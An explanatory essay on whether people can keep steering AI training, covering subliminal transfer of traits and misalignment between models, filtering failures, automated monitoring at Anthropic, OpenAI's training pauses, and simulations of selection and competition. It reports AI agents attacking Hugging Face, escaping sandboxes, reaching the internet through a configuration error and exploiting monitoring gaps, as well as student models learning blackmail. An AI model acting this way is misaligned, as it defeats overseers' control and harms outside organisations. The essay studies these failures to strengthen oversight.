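Later training can at worst erase or distort values in a model that people once trained directly. A successor model may never receive that training, in which case it must get its values from new feedback or from its predecessor's output. Bhatia and colleagues' results show that opinions can pass from one model to another through ordinary text that expresses them. Opinions can also pass through text that doesn't express them, an effect known as subliminal learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described it in 2025, and their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

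In the basic experiment, the researchers tell a model (the teacher) that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. They then have it continue lists of random numbers, and they discard any output that isn't correctly formatted numbers. A second copy of the model (the student) trains on these lists without seeing the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says owls more often than a control student trained on lists from a teacher without the instruction. Cloud and colleagues also found that misalignment could pass from teacher to student, and that computer code and written reasoning could carry traits too.

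*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) independently confirmed the main result in openly available models. Each teacher wrote 30,000 number lists, and students trained on 10,000 of them. The largest effects were for politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

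The effect was also erratic. Numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers made the Qwen student less likely to name those animals. Google's Gemma showed weaker effects than Qwen, and Mistral's Ministral showed almost none. Van der Weijden and colleagues couldn't find the signal in the numbers. A simple classifier trained to tell lists by a teacher that favored pandas from control lists scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

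Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why the effect should occur when teacher and student start from the same parameters. The core of the argument is short. Suppose that training has changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on any set of prompts then change by about J × Δ, where J is a matrix that records how much each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes a small step to bring its own outputs closer to the teacher's, measured by squared difference, its parameters change by

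step = s × Jᵀ × J × Δ

where s is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δ · step = s × |J × Δ|²

This is a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative. Whatever the prompts are about, the student moves in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. The change that made the teacher favor owls also slightly changed the numbers it generates, and by learning to imitate those numbers, the student partly makes the same change.

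The theorem doesn't specify how large the overlap is, and it covers only one small step, not a whole training run. Strictly, it also applies only if the teacher acquired its trait through training, because giving the teacher an instruction doesn't change its parameters. If the student and teacher start from different parameters, the student has a different matrix J, so its step could point in any direction relative to Δ.

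Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with separate starting points, and a later experiment supports this. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher that counted the letters in a word with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated requests. A student from the same Qwen model counted letters better after training on these answers, though still far worse than the teacher. A student from NVIDIA's Nemotron family reached 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%. Direct training raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

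Subliminal learning seems to require models from the same family, but not the exact same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect through steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that push its behaviour one way. It finds that a vector taken from one variant of OLMo 3 also helps another variant predict the first one's filtered numbers, though less well than its own vector does. This matters because companies often train new models on the output of closely related ones.

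### Is it an artefact of the training method?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a training shortcut that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to each of the model's large matrices. The addition is the product of two thin matrices, and their width, called the rank, limits how complicated a change the model can learn. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 LoRA addition to it has about 66,000 trainable parameters.

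Nief and colleagues varied the rank and found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate values. Before training, a Qwen model named wolves as its favourite animal in 8.9% of answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it named them in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead.

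The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The rank-32 student had trained with Qwen's default prompt, which says that the model is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Without that prompt, the student named wolves in only 12.9% of answers. Most of the effect came from what the trained additions did at the word "Qwen". Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a stable channel between models. This fragility is only partly reassuring, because a developer who tested the student with a different system prompt could miss a trait that appears when customers use the default one.

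In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, reported results that contradict both the claim about LoRA and the claim that transfer requires a shared starting point. They found transfer when they trained all the parameters of Pythia-160M, a small research model. They also trained many pairs of teachers and students that differed in their starting parameters, training data or design. To rule out chance, they counted how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did:

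| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting parameters and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

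Transfer between different models is usually small but occasionally large. The highest gain between Pythia models that shared neither starting parameters nor data order was 61 points. But the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text, which a developer would probably notice.

Their second method is closer to current practice. The student generates ordinary text, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every token, much as NVIDIA's specialist models did for its main model. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including some from the Qwen family. Transfer within the same Pythia model was not consistently stronger than transfer between different ones. Probabilities contain much more information than sampled numbers, and a few hundred distinct texts produced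 about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 did.

Much of this signal was easier to explain than the one in the number experiments. The students' text didn't mention animals, but the teacher still gave animal names slightly higher probabilities, and the students learned from those. When Tang and colleagues removed the animal names from the calculation, transfer fell sharply, though some remained when the teacher and student were the same model.

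The evidence so far supports Nief and colleagues' view that subliminal learning is erratic, but it doesn't support calling the effect an artefact of LoRA in general. The effect varies with the model, trait, LoRA rank and prompt, and most of the detailed work concerns harmless preferences in small models. Nobody has shown that a value such as honesty would pass reliably between frontier models through subliminal learning.

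### What a filter can catch

People who check generated data remove what they recognise as bad. If a trait can pass through lists of numbers, even a perfect check of the content would not fully block that trait.

Testing a student model only for its teacher's trait can also miss the trait it picked up most strongly. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), a teacher that loved the colour emerald could make its student favour green more than emerald. The researchers compared 30 traits at a time, such as colours, animals or cities, in 30 settings. In 678 of the 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, often a closely related one. The teacher's own trait came first in the other 222, compared with about 30 expected by chance. All the pairs were identical models trained with rank-8 LoRA, so the exact figures may not apply to other pairs, but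 a developer worried about one kind of bias should test for closely related ones too.

Filtering can also fail when the data is openly related to the trait. Google DeepMind studied three unwanted habits of Gemini models: doubting that the year is 2026, resorting to blackmail in a contrived test, and expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells them they are wrong. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts from the OLMo 3 recipe. The model acquired the doubts about the year and the tendency to blackmail when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the answers came from OLMo's original data. The negative emotion hardly depended on which model had written the answers.

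They then looked for the examples responsible for the doubts and the blackmail. About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to only those prompts with OLMo's removed the doubts about the year, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The pattern was the same for blackmail and the 5% of prompts that involved role-play. When developers only remove examples, the new model still seems to learn the teacher's habits from the remaining answers, whereas replacing them gives it examples of a different way to behave.

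Google DeepMind counts these results as evidence against subliminal learning, because the teacher and student had different starting parameters. Tang and colleagues found transfer between such models, which weakens that argument. But there are simpler explanations than subliminal learning. The remaining answers may contain mild versions of the habit that the filter missed, or the student may infer from Gemini's general style what kind of assistant it is supposed to be. In each case the trait survives in examples that look innocent, so the mechanism matters little to someone who has to filter the data.

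The choice of teacher, then, had much more influence over the doubts and the blackmail than the filter did. A developer who wants people to control what a successor inherits should have them examine the teacher before it writes anything. Asking the teacher about its preferences is not enough, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with about equally strong preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on where in their own training documents the preference appeared. A more direct check is to train a small student on the teacher's data and a control student on data from another source, then compare their behaviour.

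The same uncertainty applies to values that people want to keep. In Google DeepMind's experiments, student models doubted the date less often than their teachers but blackmailed more often. If each new model acquired a value at 80% of its predecessor's strength, about a third would remain after five models, while at 120% it would become two and a half times as strong. Either change could look tolerable if developers compared each model only with the one before, so they would need to test every model against the same standard, such as a fixed set of situations for which people have recorded how they want a model to behave.

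## How long people can steer training

Testing every model against the same standard helps only if people can act on the results. People control training in three ways: they set what it rewards, check what the model has learned, and stop a run that is going wrong. They can steer training only if they can set its rewards, while checking and stopping let them correct their mistakes.

People could lose some of their powers over training before others. Staff who write every rule may still not notice how a model has learned to satisfy those rules. Being able to halt any training run within minutes is of little use to a company if nobody sees a reason to do it.

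### Who sets the rewards

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. The index rates work on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading is level 4, which means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude reached at least level 3, where it does large parts of a task under close human direction.

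None of the work reached level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system at that level would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without people. The 26% is only a rough estimate because Anthropic's own models rated the work, using Slack messages and other internal records.

The index measures who carries out the work, but the power to set rewards depends on who chooses the goals and writes the tests. An engineer who asks Claude to make a model better at fixing bugs has chosen the goal. If Claude then picks the practice tasks, writes the tests and decides what counts as a fix, Claude has designed most of the reward, even though a person supervises. A separate rating for reward design would be a better measure of steering than the overall figure.

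OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. In September it announced an automated "research intern" that handles well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. Outside evidence from Anthropic is consistent with this. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, who said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by working alone. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It also concludes that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

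Alignment research is also becoming automated. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a test from April 2026 in which Claude agents recovered 97% of the gap on a safety research problem, while two people recovered 23%. People can calculate such a percentage only if they already know what full success would look like, so the test doesn't show that AI can find the right reward for behaviour that people don't yet know how to evaluate.

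### How much people check

About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. According to Raj, every action first passes through an automatic monitor, which blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions Anthropic analysed that month. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those transcripts reach a person each week.

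What people learn about the agents therefore depends heavily on how the automated review ranks those transcripts. Suppose a new kind of misconduct appears in 100 of the flagged transcripts each week, and the review ranks it no higher than the rest. People who read 50 transcripts a week would expect to see it about once in 20 weeks. If they also read 500 flagged transcripts a week, chosen at random, they would expect to see a case about every two weeks. A random sample would be easy to add because nobody has to know in advance what to look for.

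Human attention is already scarce. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a report on Anthropic's workforce, which found that by August, agents were working six times as many hours as the employees directing them. The agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. This suggests that people still make many of the decisions, but it also gives the company a strong reason to let agents continue without asking.

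The supply of future reviewers may shrink as well. Junior staff fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% more recently, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Technical hiring still grew overall, so the company isn't short of engineers now. But people usually learn to review difficult work by first doing easier work, and if other companies follow the same pattern, fewer people will get that practice.

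Outside checks also take time. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent internal models, whose training runs finished in July, August–September and September–October. METR's assessment ran from mid-August to late October, so about two of these runs finished during it. An annual review would miss several models.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agrees that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after that date. An earlier METR review (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk, in part because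 METR considered a staff survey weak evidence. The same doubt applies to a more recent estimate, reported in The Indian Express, by staff using the best internal model that it made them about 12 times as productive.

Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepts this drawback in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but argues that publishing the details would help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but it also means that as research speeds up, companies have more reason to withhold the evidence outsiders would need to check that research.

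### Stopping a run

OpenAI showed twice in the summer and autumn of 2026 that people could stop training. In August it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and, as Heath reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), shifted resources towards safety. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI, cites the attack on Hugging Face in July and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might reach the company's highest risk level for hacking.

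OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed both on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across isolation boundaries. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, and says the agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

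The pauses are good evidence that people could still stop training, but they came after the models had done something wrong. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, a week after the attack ended. Its later review of agent activity led it to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

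Stopping becomes more disruptive as AI does more of the work. The September pause covered internal use as well as training, so if Claude leads a quarter of a company's research, a similar pause would interrupt much of that research, including work on safety. OpenAI also relied on AI agents to test its repairs, so a complete shutdown would have removed one of its tools for making a restart safe. To keep the option of stopping, a company should make sure that people can investigate a failure without the models they have switched off.

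### Why theory gives no dates

The models of collapse and selection describe what happens from one training round to the next. Their equations don't include how long a round takes, so they can predict that an answer will become rare after ten rounds, but not in which year.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, take an AI generation to be one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. Suppose an AI system that helps people gets nothing in return and grows 5% less per generation than a rival that doesn't help. Its size relative to that rival will halve in about 14 generations. This takes three and a half years with three-month generations and 14 years with one-year generations. If each generation lasted only six weeks, it would take about 19 months.

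Anthropic's recent internal models have come roughly six weeks apart, but they may not count as generations in Lo and Zhao's sense, because a model can finish training without anyone deploying it or using it to train the next one. The calculation also assumes that the 5% cost stays the same when generations get shorter. Converting a result into years therefore requires a forecast of how training will change, which the theory does not provide.

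### Selection by an imperfect test

Developers choose which models to build on partly by testing them for alignment. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates repeated rounds of this selection. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has one score for how good it looks on the test and another for how much good it does. Models with better test results leave more descendants. A belief counts as deceptive if it looks good on the test but does harm.

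In the simplest version, both scores follow bell curves centred on zero with a correlation ρ. The share of beliefs that are deceptive at the start is then

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

which is 25% if the test is unrelated to true value, 17% if the correlation is 0.5 and 10% if it is 0.8. Half of all beliefs look bad on the test. If selection removed all of those and treated the rest alike, the deceptive share would double, even though no belief had become worse. The simulations moved part of the way in this direction. With a correlation of zero, the deceptive share ended at about 35%, while with a perfect correlation it fell to zero.

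In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When 10% came from the deceptive cluster, about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Comparing 10% with 32% overstates the increase, because the 32% also includes harmful beliefs from the other clusters. The neutral cluster's average value is just above zero, so some of its beliefs probably met the definition of deceptive from the start.

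Eicher then let developers respond. Making the test a better guide to true value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered test scores, which could deter a company that competes on them. Updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when used alone. Eicher got the best results by combining both measures with mutation, which randomly replaces some beliefs in each new model. The deceptive share fell by 8.7 percentage points, true value rose, and test scores hardly changed.

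The simulation may overstate the problem because only its test penalizes harmful beliefs, whereas in reality people also notice some harm after release and react to it. It may understate the problem because the simulated models don't try to fool the test, and real ones sometimes do. The simulation makes all evaluators identical and represents beliefs as pairs of numbers instead of behaviour learned from text. The results are good support for improving tests as models change, but they don't show how quickly real models would become deceptive.

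### When AI no longer depends on people

Lo and Zhao ask whether AI systems can keep helping people as they multiply and compete for resources. In their model, each copy of an AI system is either self-directed, using all its resources for its own growth, or aligned, giving up a fraction c of its growth to help people. In each generation, with probability p, a shock such as a shared software fault hits every copy at once. People then restore some of the copies and try to favour the aligned ones, helping an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.

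Helping people then works like insurance. It is costly in normal times but improves a system's chances of recovery after a shock. If people provide restoration and nothing else, the share of aligned behaviour that competition favours is

p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p) × a/(2s − 1)

limited to values between 0 and 1. Here a is the AI system's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. The second term measures help that people give to self-directed copies by mistake. The third grows as AI systems need people less.

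For example, let the chance of a shock be 2% per generation and the cost of helping people 5%:

| How accurately people favour aligned copies | AI's ability to restore itself, relative to people's | Favoured share of aligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 40% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 100% | 41% or more | 0% |
| 80% | 0% | 7% |
| 80% | 5% | 0% |

Competition can thus stop favouring alignment long before AI systems become independent of people. If people's judgements are 80% accurate, even a small ability to recover without people is enough for this to happen. The accuracy of those judgements matters at least as much as how far the systems depend on people.

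People can do much better by rewarding aligned systems in normal times as well, for example with computing power or investment. Alignment then becomes the best strategy for every copy if

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

where B is the size of the reward as a fraction of a copy's normal growth. At 80% accuracy and a cost of 5%, a reward of about 8.3% is enough, however well the AI can restore itself. This lever weakens if AI systems come to earn so much without people that no reward people can afford makes much difference. People may also stop using it, since judging AI systems takes effort while everyone shares the benefit.

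Penalties are less reliable. Lo and Zhao find that if people can't judge perfectly, overly strong penalties favour systems that appear to comply or that evade control. Alignment produced by restrictions also erodes once the restrictions end, unless people keep rewarding it.

The model assumes that a system's tendency to help people passes to its successors and that competition decides which systems spread. Developers currently choose what to train and can deliberately change a successor's values, so the model fits a future with much weaker human control better than it fits today. It also treats helping people as one fixed kind of service. It is more immediately useful for identifying when a lapse in oversight would be hard to reverse. This happens once AI systems can recover and grow without people, because they then lose little by ignoring people.

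### What the forecasts cover

Published forecasts are about how soon AI will do AI research. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. This is a company target, so OpenAI could miss it without automation having stalled, and people might still be setting rewards if it succeeds.

Other estimates are earlier. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment and did not see the unredacted version. thezvi cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. thezvi also puts current progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario the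 AI Futures Project published in 2025.

These dates depend on the shape of the curve. Anthropic put the share that Claude leads at 1% in February and 26% in August. If that share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 90% near the end of 2027. If the odds instead keep multiplying by the same factor, it will reach 90% in early 2027. The two data points fit both curves equally well. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it warns that it may have missed some.

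Recent expectations for the pace of AI progress have also been too low. According to thezvi, the METR team did not expect substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These low forecasts are a good reason not to count on slow progress, though one year of faster progress is limited evidence about the next.

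None of these forecasts predicts when people will lose the ability to steer. According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes one possible future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000 while people keep control of the direction. It is less clear whether they could check the results, since each person would be responsible for work that now takes 100 to 1,000 people. People could therefore lose the ability to check results well before AI research is fully automated, but keep the ability to set goals for some time afterwards.

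### Measures to prolong oversight

The most direct measure is for the developer to repeat the steering test for every new model, rather than once a year, because the losses build up with each generation. The developer changes the human feedback on some harmless quality, such as the length of answers, then retrains a small copy of the model and measures how much of the change appears in its behaviour. If that share fell from 80% to 65% and then to 50% over three successive models, people would have a warning while their feedback still had an effect. The developer should sometimes also test a more important value, such as honesty, because a model may respond less well to feedback about honesty than to feedback about length.

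According to the theory of selection, a reserve of human data can stabilise training. Developers could also keep part of that reserve out of training and use it as a fixed standard for checking and comparing successive models, as long as people had made the judgements in it without AI help.

Provenance records would help developers trace mistakes. Each record would list the person or model that wrote a training example, whoever graded it, and the version of the rules that applied. If a teacher model turned out to have a hidden fault, the developer could find every successor that had learned from it and replace the affected data. But the records would be only as reliable as the information people entered. If an annotator copied a label from a chatbot, the record would still list the label as human.

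The European Union already requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose some information about synthetic training data. Under its July 2025 template for public summaries of training data, providers report whether they trained on synthetic data that they or others acting for them had created with AI, what kind of data it was, and which models generated it. This could reveal that several companies depend on the same teacher model and may share its biases. It would not show what principles the teacher followed or whether anyone checked its output, so the template is more useful for tracing how models influence each other than for judging whether people still influence training.

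Outside evaluators who work inside a company could do more. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own employees. METR's assessment is separate from this plan, but it suggests that continuous access would help, since models change within weeks, and that evaluators need to be able to publish enough evidence for others to judge their conclusions. METR could not publish that much, but it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and that they mattered to its findings.

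Evaluators can tell a company to stop a training run, but they can't force it to. Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to The Next Web. With such a mechanism, a company could stop without worrying that its rivals would carry on. No such agreement exists, and President Trump has rejected calls for new rules. For now, each company decides whether to stop its own runs, and it would lose time and money by stopping.
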